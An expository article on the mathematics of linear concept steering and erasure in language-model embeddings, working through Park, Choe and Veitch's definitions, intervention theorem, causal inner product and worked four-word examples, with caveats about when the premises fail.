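# Formal guarantees for linear concept steering in neural network embedding spaces

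## Representations, concepts and what a guarantee has to state

Linear concept steering is a method for changing the output of a neural network without retraining it. As the network processes an input, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the input. To get more of a concept in the output, such as French instead of English, an engineer adds a fixed vector to one of these vectors before the computation continues. Linear erasure applies a linear map to the same vectors, sometimes with a constant shift, so that simple predictors can no longer recover the concept from them. Both methods assume that networks represent concepts as directions in a vector space. Formal guarantees are theorems that establish, given certain premises, what these edits change and what they leave unchanged.

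### How a language model turns a vector into probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could follow a given text, the context. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, but the theory treats them all as words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, describe the last step of the computation with two sets of vectors. The model maps each context x to a vector λ(x), the embedding. It also stores a vector γ(y) of the same length, the unembedding, for each word y in its vocabulary. LLaMA-2, the Meta model on which they ran their experiments, has about 32,000 such words. The probability of the next word is then

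P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two vectors. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The softmax function divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, which gives probabilities that add up to one. For example, if the embedding of the context "Long live the" has inner product 2 with the vector for "king", 1 with "queen" and 0 with "people", the softmax over a toy vocabulary of these three words gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

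Because the sum in the denominator involves every word, a single probability is awkward to control. Ratios are easier. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the logit is the function that takes p to its log-odds. When the choice lies between just two words, y₀ and y₁, the denominator cancels and the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ are

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

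The right-hand side is linear in the embedding. Adding a vector v to λ(x) therefore changes the log-odds by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) in every context, and much of the exact theory of steering builds on this result.

However, this linear relationship holds only at the last layer. A language model builds its embedding in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer before, and only the last layer's vector is multiplied directly with the word vectors. A vector added at an intermediate layer passes through all the remaining layers, which are not linear, so the softmax formula does not determine its effect on the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theorems based on this formula cover only the last layer, whereas experimenters mostly find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers.

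### Concepts and word analogies

In this literature, a concept is a factor of variation that one can change while holding the rest fixed. Park and colleagues consider only binary concepts and give each an order, such as male to female, so that a direction's sign shows which way the concept changes. They define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

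The idea that such a concept is a direction comes from systems that predate today's language models. These systems gave each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed testing these vectors with analogies. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) states that the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman" should appear as the vector equation king − queen = man − woman. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result, excluding the three words in the question. The paper's own vectors, also named GloVe, answered 75% of a set of 19,544 such questions correctly.

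That figure depends heavily on the questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, assembled 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their GloVe vectors, trained with the original settings, scored 80.4% on the older test but averaged 28.5% on the new one, so poorly trained vectors do not explain the drop. Results also varied widely between relations. A second model, which compresses a table of word co-occurrences, correctly answered 77% of the questions on capitals and countries and 71% of those on regular plurals, but only 25% of those on male and female forms such as "actor" and "actress", and almost none on animals and their shelters. Low accuracy does not prove that the vectors lack a relation, since they may encode it in a form that subtraction cannot retrieve. Gladkova and colleagues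 leave both explanations open. To explain why simple offsets work where they do, Korchinski and Bahri (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from a model in which each word has a set of binary attributes that govern which words occur together.

### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park and colleagues observe that people who call a concept "linearly represented" can mean at least three things. The first, from the analogy tests, is that the differences within all counterfactual pairs lie in a common subspace, usually a single line. The second, about measurement, is that a linear probe can predict the concept. A linear probe is a linear function of a representation, and it usually puts the log-odds of the concept at β · λ + b, where the vector β and the number b are fitted on labelled examples. The third, about intervention, is that adding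 a steering vector changes the concept in the output, ideally without changing anything else.

A successful probe does not by itself show that steering will work. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation (the step from input to vector) and using it (the step from vector to output). A probe tests formation. It can detect information that the rest of the network ignores, in which case adding the probe's direction may have no useful effect on the output.

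Probes and steering vectors also differ mathematically, although a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this difference precise by examining how each transforms under a change of coordinates. Suppose a representation has two coordinates and we double the scale of the first. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) because it is a displacement and scales with the space. A probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two arrays now point in different directions, though the model's behaviour has not changed. Using a probe as a steering vector therefore requires additional structure, an inner product, to convert one into the other.

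Most steering vectors are computed without probes. The standard method, contrastive activation addition, runs the model on pairs of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and averages the differences between the resulting internal vectors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists honesty, harmlessness and refusal among the behaviours that researchers have controlled with steering vectors. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the method's inventors noted that the strength of its effect varies between behaviours and that very large multiples of the vector make the text less fluent.

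### Adding a vector and removing a subspace

Write h for a representation at any layer. Adding a vector replaces h by h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Removing a direction replaces h by

h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v,

which subtracts whatever part of h lies along v. This second edit is a projection, meaning a linear map that has no further effect when one applies it again, and it extends from one direction to a subspace of several. Many erasure methods allow an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a constant shift.

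Addition moves every input by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. A probe that could tell French contexts from English ones before the edit can still do so at that layer once its constant term is adjusted. Projection removes the differences between inputs along v. Experimenters nevertheless often use one vector for both edits. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues, who computed a difference of averages for refusal, added it to the model's internal vectors, and separately projected it out. Both edits changed the model's behaviour, and both counted as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length affects only the addition, so the evidence concerns two different mathematical objects. A theorem about one edit therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the other.

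### The five parts of a guarantee

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that "steering works robustly across diverse concepts, models, and tasks". The paper offers this as a summary of evidence and adds that steering by itself guarantees nothing about robustness or safety. A theorem has to specify what this sentence leaves open: which vector is inserted at which layer, what must be true of the model, what stays unchanged, on which inputs, and how closely.

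Specifying what is edited means specifying a layer, a set of token positions, an operation and a strength. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) defines steering, as commonly applied in practice, as adding a scaled vector at every token position in the context, whereas the softmax theorems concern only the final vector, which the model multiplies by the word vectors. Yao and colleagues would also require a claim to specify the procedure that produced the vector and the changes of coordinates under which the claim should still hold.

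Some premises are easier to check than others. Whether a model ends in a softmax is clear from its design. But the premise that all counterfactual pairs for a concept differ along exactly one direction is an idealisation, and Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy it only approximately. If a premise fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the effect of the edit has to be tested by experiment.

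Readers most easily overestimate what a guarantee protects. In the three-word vocabulary, adding to the embedding a vector whose inner product is 2 with the vector for "queen" and 0 with the other two raises the probability of "queen" to about 71%. The log-odds of "king" against "people" stay at exactly 2, so a theorem that protects those log-odds holds. Yet the probability of "people" falls from 9.0% to 3.5%, because the three words share a fixed total. Protecting the whole distribution requires a different measure, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, which is the average of log [P(y)/Q(y)] over words y drawn from P and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Here the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is about 0.45. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses KL divergence to define the aim of steering as reaching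 a set level of the target concept with the least off-target change. Erasure theorems instead concern what a linear predictor can still learn from the edited representation. They work with the covariance between the representation and the concept, where covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Such a result need not constrain the model's output.

A guarantee must also state which inputs it applies to. Steering can have the right effect on average and still fail on many individual inputs, and such failures are common. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that contrastive activation addition pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. A guarantee that holds for every possible embedding rules out such failures for the quantity it covers, but one about the average over a collection of texts does not,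 and it may no longer hold when the texts change.

Finally, a guarantee's conclusion may be exact or may come with an error bound. Lee and colleagues include a tolerance in their proposed definition of linear representation. For a given model, layer and input distribution, a feature is linearly represented if some linear predictor's expected loss is below a stated threshold. A tolerance in the premise does not by itself bound the effect of steering. For example, v might have inner product 0.01 with a word difference to which it should be orthogonal. By the log-odds formula, adding αv then shifts the log-odds between those two words by 0.01α, which is negligible when α is small but a full unit when α is 100.

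The same formula gives a small but complete guarantee. If a model ends in a softmax and a vector v satisfies v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = 0 for two words y₀ and y₁, then adding any multiple of v to the last-layer embedding leaves the log-odds between those words unchanged in every context. The proof is a single substitution and requires no assumptions about concepts. The result is correspondingly weak. It covers only one pair of words, and both can become improbable while the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. To protect a concept, a theorem must show that a single vector works for all the word pairs that express it, which requires assumptions about how the model arranges its words.

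## The exact definitions and the theorem about adding a concept

Park and colleagues prove that adding a single vector can change a concept in every pair of words that expresses it without changing other concepts. The proof takes a few lines of algebra given the definitions, so almost everything open to dispute is in the definitions.

### Concepts as variables

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable W that depends on the context and affects the next word. W is 0 or 1. For the concept male to female, 0 means male. Y(0) and Y(1) are the two words of a counterfactual pair drawn at random from the concept's list of pairs. With a second concept Z, Y(w, z) is the word for which W = w and Z = z. W and Z are causally separable if Y(w, z) is well defined for all four combinations of w and z. If W is male to female and Z is capitalisation, the four words are "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen".

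The framework also assumes that the value of the concept can be read from the word alone, so "king" always implies W = 0. The model need not contain anything that corresponds to W. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk about this work, Veitch (2023) describes concepts as things people can articulate, which "don't need to have an ontological status for the model".

Defining concepts by pairs of single words excludes many that people want to steer. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it so. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept that does not fit naturally into counterfactual pairs either, although researchers found a direction for it in Anthropic's Claude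 3 Sonnet. Even for male to female, some obvious pairs cannot be used. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no vector of its own.

### The direction among word vectors

For a vector v, let Cone(v) be the set of all multiples αv with α > 0, which is the ray from the origin through v. By Definition 2.1, γ̄_W is an unembedding representation of W if

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) ∈ Cone(γ̄_W) almost surely.

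"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the pair. A vocabulary contains finitely many pairs, so in effect the condition covers every pair on the list. For example, the difference between "queen" and "king" must be an exact multiple α of the difference between "woman" and "man". Because α is positive, the two differences must point in the same direction, though their lengths may differ.

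The measurement theorem (2.2) follows at once. For every embedding λ,

logit P(Y = Y(1) | Y ∈ {Y(0), Y(1)}, λ) = α λ · γ̄_W,

where α > 0 depends on the pair but not on the context. By the softmax formula the left-hand side equals λ · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))), and Definition 2.1 lets us replace the difference by αγ̄_W. So if we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the product λ · γ̄_W settles which is likelier, and the same direction works for every other pair.

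An ordinary linear probe can also pick up concepts that correlate with its target in the training data. For example, if the French texts used to fit a probe for French were disproportionately about men, the probe could partly measure gender. The unembedding representation comes from word pairs that differ only in W, so Park and colleagues suggest viewing it as an ideal probe.

### The direction among contexts

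Steering changes the embedding of a context, so it needs a direction in that space. Park and colleagues start from contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which should differ in the gender of the word they predict and in nothing else. By Definition 2.3, λ̄_W is an embedding representation of W if λ₁ − λ₀ ∈ Cone(λ̄_W) for any context embeddings λ₀ and λ₁ that satisfy

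P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

and, for each concept Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

The inequality means that λ₁ makes the target value more likely. Since P(W, Z) = P(W) P(Z | W), the equation is equivalent to P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). For a next word of a given gender, both contexts must give the same probability that it begins with a capital. The overall probability of a capital could still rise if capitals were more common among the female words.

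### The lemma and the intervention theorem

Lemma 2.4 connects the two directions. If λ̄_W is the embedding representation of W, and γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are the unembedding representations of W and of a causally separable concept Z, then

λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0.

The proof uses two contexts, with embeddings λ₀ and λ₁, that meet the conditions of Definition 2.3, and only the four words Y(w, z). Knowing W leaves two of these words, which differ only in Z. If Z has the same probability in both contexts once W is known, the log-odds within that pair are also the same. By Theorem 2.2 these log-odds are αλ₀ · γ̄_Z and αλ₁ · γ̄_Z, so (λ₁ − λ₀) · γ̄_Z = 0. The inequality gives (λ₁ − λ₀) · γ̄_W > 0 in the same way. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W, the lemma follows.

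The lemma also has a converse. Let d be the dimension of the space, and suppose that d − 1 concepts are causally separable from W and that their unembedding representations, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. Then any vector that satisfies the lemma's two conditions is the embedding representation of W, because the d − 1 equations restrict the vector to a line and the inequality selects one of the line's two directions.

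Theorem 2.5, the intervention theorem, describes what happens when we add cλ̄_W to an embedding λ:

- Take two words that differ only in Z. Given that the next word is one of them, the probability of each stays the same for every c.
- Take two words that differ only in W. Given that the next word is one of them, the probability of the word with W = 1 rises as c grows.

The proof applies Theorem 2.2 to the edited embedding. For two words that differ only in Z, the log-odds are

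α(λ + cλ̄_W) · γ̄_Z = αλ · γ̄_Z + αc (λ̄_W · γ̄_Z) = αλ · γ̄_Z,

because the lemma makes the middle term's inner product zero. For two words that differ only in W, the log-odds are αλ · γ̄_W + αc (λ̄_W · γ̄_W). The lemma makes the coefficient of c positive, so they rise in a straight line.

This holds for every embedding and every c, but it does not determine which c to use. A context that strongly favours "king" needs a larger c than one where "king" and "queen" are almost equally likely. Since α varies between pairs, a c that makes "queen" more likely than "king" may still leave "actor" more likely than "actress".

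### An example with four words

A two-dimensional example shows why the vector to add differs from the direction in word space. Let "king" have the vector (0, 0), "queen" (2, 0), "King" (1, 1) and "Queen" (3, 1).

Both gender differences, queen − king and Queen − King, equal (2, 0), so the gender direction among the words is (1, 0). Both capitalisation differences equal (1, 1). By the lemma, the vector to add must have a positive inner product with (1, 0) and a zero inner product with (1, 1). Only (1, −1) and its positive multiples satisfy both conditions.

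Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 per unit, as adding (1, −1) does. But (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, so it would also raise the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 1 per unit. Adding (1, −1) leaves those log-odds unchanged. The table starts from the embedding (−1, 0) and adds two units of each vector.

| Word | Before | After adding 2 × (1, −1) | After adding 2 × (1, 0) |
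|---|---|---|---|
| king | 64% | 9% | 3% |
| queen | 9% | 64% | 24% |
| King | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| Queen | 3% | 24% | 64% |

Both edits raise the combined probability of the female words from 12% to 88%, so measuring only gender would not distinguish them. The first edit leaves the combined probability of the capitalised words at 27%, while the second raises it to 73%.

Likewise, the vector that changes capitalisation without changing gender is (0, 1), although the capitalisation differences between the words are (1, 1). In each case, the right vector depends on both the target concept and the concepts to be protected.

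### Probabilities within a pair

Each probability in Theorem 2.5 is conditional on the next word being one of two given words, so the theorem places no constraint on the rest of the vocabulary. If we add a fifth word to the example, "people", with the vector (0, −2), its probability is 39% before the edit. After adding 2 × (1, −1), it is 83%, while "queen" goes only from 5% to 11%. Every log-odds that the theorem guarantees will stay constant does so, but steering towards female words mainly raises the probability of a word with no gender. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues give a similar example with the context "He is my", where adding a probe's direction raises the probability of "friend".

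The 2023 paper's verbal summary of the theorem is broader than the theorem itself. According to the summary, adding λ̄_W changes the probability of the target concept but not of off-target concepts, without the restriction to a pair. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses this stronger property to define a linear representation of W as a vector that, when added with any positive strength in any context, increases P(W = 1) and leaves P(Z) unchanged for every causally separable Z. The definition therefore requires for overall probabilities what Theorem 2.5 derived for pairs. A linear representation now steers correctly by definition, but it must still be shown that such a vector exists.

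The later definition also covers concepts without counterfactual pairs, such as whether a word denotes an animal, but it places a strict requirement on them. The paper proves that, after a suitable choice of coordinates and origin, every animal word must have the same inner product with the concept's representation. Otherwise, making animal words more likely would also favour "dog" over "cat", or the reverse.

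Readers can easily confuse the two definitions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives the effect-based version and states its condition for all embeddings in the space, but credits it to the earlier paper. Someone who learned the theory from Xiong could think Park and colleagues had proved that counterfactual directions cause no off-target change, when this is part of the definition of "represent" in the later work.

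### How much the exact premises require

Real word vectors do not meet Definition 2.1 exactly. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) scores a concept by the cosine of the angle between two of its difference vectors, where 1 means perfectly parallel. It reports that networks in realistic settings seldom reach 1. How far the theorem still holds under a small deviation is a separate mathematical question.

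Exactness for two concepts at once constrains a model more than the definition suggests. Go from "king" to "reine" by way of "queen", and then by way of "roi". Both routes add up to the same vector. If every gender step is a multiple of one direction and every language step is a multiple of another, the two gender steps must have equal length, and so must the two language steps. Park and colleagues allow α to differ between king/queen and roi/reine, but when both concepts have exact and distinct directions it cannot. The four words form a parallelogram, and in every context

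P(queen) × P(roi) = P(king) × P(reine).

A bilingual text about Elizabeth II and Louis XIV might reach a point where the next word should be either "queen" or "roi". A model with exact directions cannot make both of those words likely while keeping "king" and "reine" unlikely.

Another difficulty is that two words can differ in several ways. The LessWrong essay *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that Definition 2.1 tacitly assigns each pair to one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in initial letter and playing-card rank. If each of these were a concept with an exact direction, all three would have the same direction, up to sign, because they share a pair. No vector could then steer gender while protecting the initial letter. Nguyen and Leng make the same objection and respond by computing directions from whole contrasting prompts.

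The proof of the lemma begins with two contexts that satisfy the conditions in Definition 2.3, but neither the definition nor the lemma guarantees that such contexts exist. Whether they do depends on what "any context embeddings" includes.

Suppose first that it ranges over the embeddings that a model actually produces. The conditions include an exact equation for every causally separable concept, and two real sentences are unlikely to satisfy even one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make this precise. It proves that, for a randomly initialised transformer after any finite number of training steps, two different prompts have probability zero of receiving identical last-token vectors. The proof relies on the network being a real-analytic function of its parameters, which roughly means that a power series describes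 it near every point. An equation between such functions holds either for all parameter settings or only for a set of measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues do not discuss steering, but their reasoning applies to the equation (λ₁ − λ₀) · (γ(King) − γ(king)) = 0, because it is of the same kind and some parameter settings violate it. So in exact arithmetic, almost surely no pair of real contexts meets the conditions of Definition 2.3. The reasoning also applies to the parallel word differences of Definition 2.1.

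The definition covers all qualifying pairs, so if there are none, every vector trivially counts as an embedding representation of W, and Theorem 2.5 is false. In the four-word example, suppose the model produces only the embeddings (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), changes the capitalisation log-odds, so the pair does not qualify and the definition excludes nothing. The vector (1, 0) then counts as an embedding representation of gender, although adding it shifts the log-odds of "King" against "king". The lemma therefore needs the premise that at least one qualifying pair exists. Park and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, prompts that directly satisfy the definition are hard to find.

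If the definition covers every vector in the space, including those no text produces, the qualifying differences are all the vectors v with v · γ̄_W > 0 and v · γ̄_Z = 0 for every separable Z. They lie on one ray only if the off-target directions span d − 1 dimensions and γ̄_W lies outside that span. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096-dimensional vectors, so this would require 4,095 independent off-target directions. If there are fewer, and γ̄_W is outside their span, the qualifying differences point in many directions and W has no embedding representation. If γ̄_W is inside their span, no differences qualify, so every vector trivially satisfies the definition.

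The useful part of the theorem does not need Definition 2.3. Its proof uses only Definition 2.1 and the lemma's two conditions, so one can take those conditions as premises. Any v with v · γ̄_W > 0, and with v · γ̄_Z = 0 for each concept Z on a stated list, will then raise W within its pairs and preserve the listed concepts within theirs. Many such vectors may exist, and they may differ in their effects on everything outside the list, but anyone with access to the word vectors can check the premises directly.

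The lemma also limits how many concepts the exact theory can cover. If the concepts in a set are mutually causally separable and each has both kinds of representation, their unembedding directions must be linearly independent. Otherwise, one direction would be a combination of the others, and its inner product with its own embedding representation would have to be both positive and zero. A d-dimensional space therefore allows at most d such concepts. By contrast, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly accessible features a layer can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With more than d features, the lemma's orthogonality conditions cannot all hold exactly.

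### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the framework on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between counterfactual word vectors to estimate γ̄_W. They often had few pairs to average, with 63 for singular to plural, 11 for male to female and four for pronoun to possessive. To test whether the differences shared a direction, they left out each pair in turn, estimated the direction from the rest, and projected the left-out difference onto it. The left-out differences aligned with the estimated direction much more than the differences from 100,000 random word pairs did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The results support an approximate version of Definition 2.1 for most of the concepts.

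The test of the measurement theorem used contexts of random length from French and Spanish Wikipedia, just over 200 in each language. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated the two groups, but the male-to-female direction did not.

The steering experiment needed an embedding representation of each concept. Suitable pairs of prompts were hard to find, so the researchers computed the vector from γ̄_W using an estimated causal inner product. They then took 15 contexts, written by ChatGPT-4, for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", and added each concept's vector to the last-layer embedding at strengths from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and barely changed those of "King" against "king". The capitalisation vector raised the second and barely changed the first, and the French-to-Spanish vector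 had little effect on either.

The agreement across contexts is weaker evidence than it looks because, under the softmax formula, adding any vector at the last layer shifts a pair's log-odds linearly and by the same amount in every context. The experiment does test whether the computed vector is nearly orthogonal to the word-vector differences for pairs whose log-odds should stay fixed, which is a property of the word vectors.

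Park and colleagues also list the five most likely next words in the entire vocabulary after "Long live the" as the strength of the male-to-female vector increases. The table gives each word's rank at each strength, and a dash means the word is outside the top five.

| Next word | Strength 0 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
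| King | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| queen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `_` | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| lady | – | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| woman | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| women | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |

The target changes as intended. By 0.1, both forms of "queen" have overtaken both forms of "king", and at 0.3 "king" is no longer in the top five.

The ranks also show that the exact premises do not fully hold. Before any steering, "king" ranks above "King" but "Queen" ranks above "queen". If capitalisation had an exact direction, the lower-case form would have to be more likely in both pairs or in neither. Between 0.1 and 0.2, "queen" overtakes "Queen". By Theorem 2.5, a gender edit should not change the odds within that pair. The plotted log-odds for capitalisation covered only "King" against "king", so they could not show this change. The ranks do not show how large the change is, and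 a small one is enough to swap two words that are nearly tied.

The underscore token `_`, which has nothing to do with gender, rises from fifth place to third at 0.2 and drops out of the top five at 0.3. Its probability may not have increased, because both forms of "king" fell below it. But its odds relative to "king" did increase, and Theorem 2.5 does not rule that out.

The theorem determines little about which word becomes most likely, as two further contexts show. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the most likely token at strength 0.2 is "em", the beginning of words such as "emperor", and "king" still ranks above "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" does not rank first at any listed strength, and the most likely word at 0.3 and 0.4 is "woman".

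## The choice of inner product and the assumptions behind it

Theorem 2.5 requires a direction in the space of context embeddings, but Park and colleagues derived the vectors they added to LLaMA-2's embeddings from pairs of words. They converted the word directions into context directions with an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles by assigning a number to any two vectors. The Euclidean dot product is one of infinitely many inner products, and training does not determine which one to use, so the conversion requires additional assumptions.

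### Coordinate changes that leave the softmax alone

Let A be an invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ the transpose of its inverse. Replace every embedding λ by Aλ and every word vector γ by A⁻ᵀγ + β, where β is any fixed vector. The product in the softmax becomes

(Aλ) · (A⁻ᵀγ + β) = λ · γ + (Aλ) · β.

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels and leaves every probability unchanged in every context. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, as Park and colleagues point out, so it has the same value whichever set of coordinates is used.

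The angle between two concept directions can change without affecting the model's probabilities. In the four-word example, the gender direction (1, 0) and the capitalisation direction (1, 1) meet at 45 degrees. Replacing each word vector (a, b) by (a − b, b) and each embedding (a, b) by (a, a + b) leaves the probabilities the same. But it moves "King" from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and "Queen" from (3, 1) to (2, 1), while "king" and "queen" stay where they were, so the two directions are now at right angles.

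The angle between two word-vector directions can therefore differ between parameter settings that produce identical behaviour. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular setting and that its geometry can be measured. However, they argue that researchers should show that the geometry recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general than a single run.

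### Why a probe does not determine a steering vector

Under this change of coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av because it is a displacement, and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw so that its readings stay the same. Differences between word vectors transform in the same way as probes, which is consistent with their role in Theorem 2.2.

A rule f that turns each probe w into a displacement without favouring any coordinates must satisfy f(A⁻ᵀw) = A f(w) for every invertible A. In two or more dimensions, the only such f sends every probe to zero (Yao and colleagues, Proposition 3.2).

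A two-dimensional example shows why. Let w = (1, 0), the probe that reads off the first coordinate. Changing coordinates from (a, b) to (a, ta + sb), with s nonzero, preserves the first coordinate, so w stays the same and f(w) must too. If f(w) = (a, b), then b = ta + sb for every t and every nonzero s, which is possible only if a and b are both zero. The general proof applies the same argument to an arbitrary probe.

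An inner product converts probe weights into a displacement, but the conversion is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve the inner product's lengths. If only direction matters, uniform rescaling is also harmless. Experimenters often skip the conversion. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to representations and compares the two by cosine. A difference of averages needs no conversion because it is already a displacement.

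The proposition covers rules whose only input is the probe. A rule that also uses the model's other vectors can do better. Let Cov(γ) be the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. A change of coordinates also changes this matrix, so Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W becomes A Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, as a displacement should. This makes Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W a candidate steering vector, but it may still affect other concepts. The causal inner product is an attempt to address this.

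### The causal inner product

Any inner product on word-vector differences has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = u · Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix with u · Mu > 0 for every nonzero u. By Definition 3.1 of Park and colleagues, it is a causal inner product if

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

Theorem 3.2 connects the embedding and unembedding spaces. Suppose that for each concept W there are d − 1 other concepts, each causally separable from W, whose unembedding directions form a basis together with γ̄_W. Then Mγ̄_W is the embedding representation λ̄_W, up to a positive factor. The proof shows that Mγ̄_W meets the two conditions of Lemma 2.4. The product (Mγ̄_W) · γ̄_W is positive because M is positive definite, and (Mγ̄_W) · γ̄_Z is zero for any concept Z causally separable from W, by the definition of a causal inner product. Because the unembedding directions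 form a basis, only one direction can meet both conditions, so Mγ̄_W must point in the same direction as λ̄_W.

In the four-word example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (a − b, 2b − a) defines a causal inner product. It sends the gender direction (1, 0) to (1, −1) and the capitalisation direction (1, 1) to (0, 1), which are the two correct steering vectors. This inner product is the ordinary dot product in the new coordinates above, where the direction among the words is the same as the vector to add.

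The theorem assumes that a causal inner product exists. No such inner product exists if γ̄_W is a linear combination of the directions of concepts separable from W, because γ̄_W would then have to be orthogonal to itself.

The demanding basis requirement is needed only to make the answer unique. With fewer concepts, Mγ̄_W still meets the lemma's two conditions for every concept that has a direction and is separable from W, which is enough for steering.

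### From the definition to a formula

To find M, Park and colleagues rely on an assumption about the vocabulary. They consider it infeasible to collect many concept directions and solve for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal, because this needs too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. Assumption 3.3 states that if γ is the vector of a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ are independent whenever W and Z are causally separable. The proof needs only that they be uncorrelated. Intuitively, knowing that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary with each token counted once, not running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated.

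Theorem 3.4 also assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are d concepts which are all separable from one another. This is stronger than the condition in Theorem 3.2, where the companions of W need not be separable among themselves. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the d unembedding directions, each scaled to length one under the causal inner product. Orthogonality then means GᵀMG = I, where I is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The columns of MG are embedding representations, and by Assumption 3.3 their products with a random word vector are uncorrelated. So GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix, which we can write as D⁻¹. Substituting for M gives

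Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D.

The assumptions do not determine D. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations, which leaves d numbers open, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues state that they have no principle for choosing them. They set D = I, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and the steering vector

λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_W.

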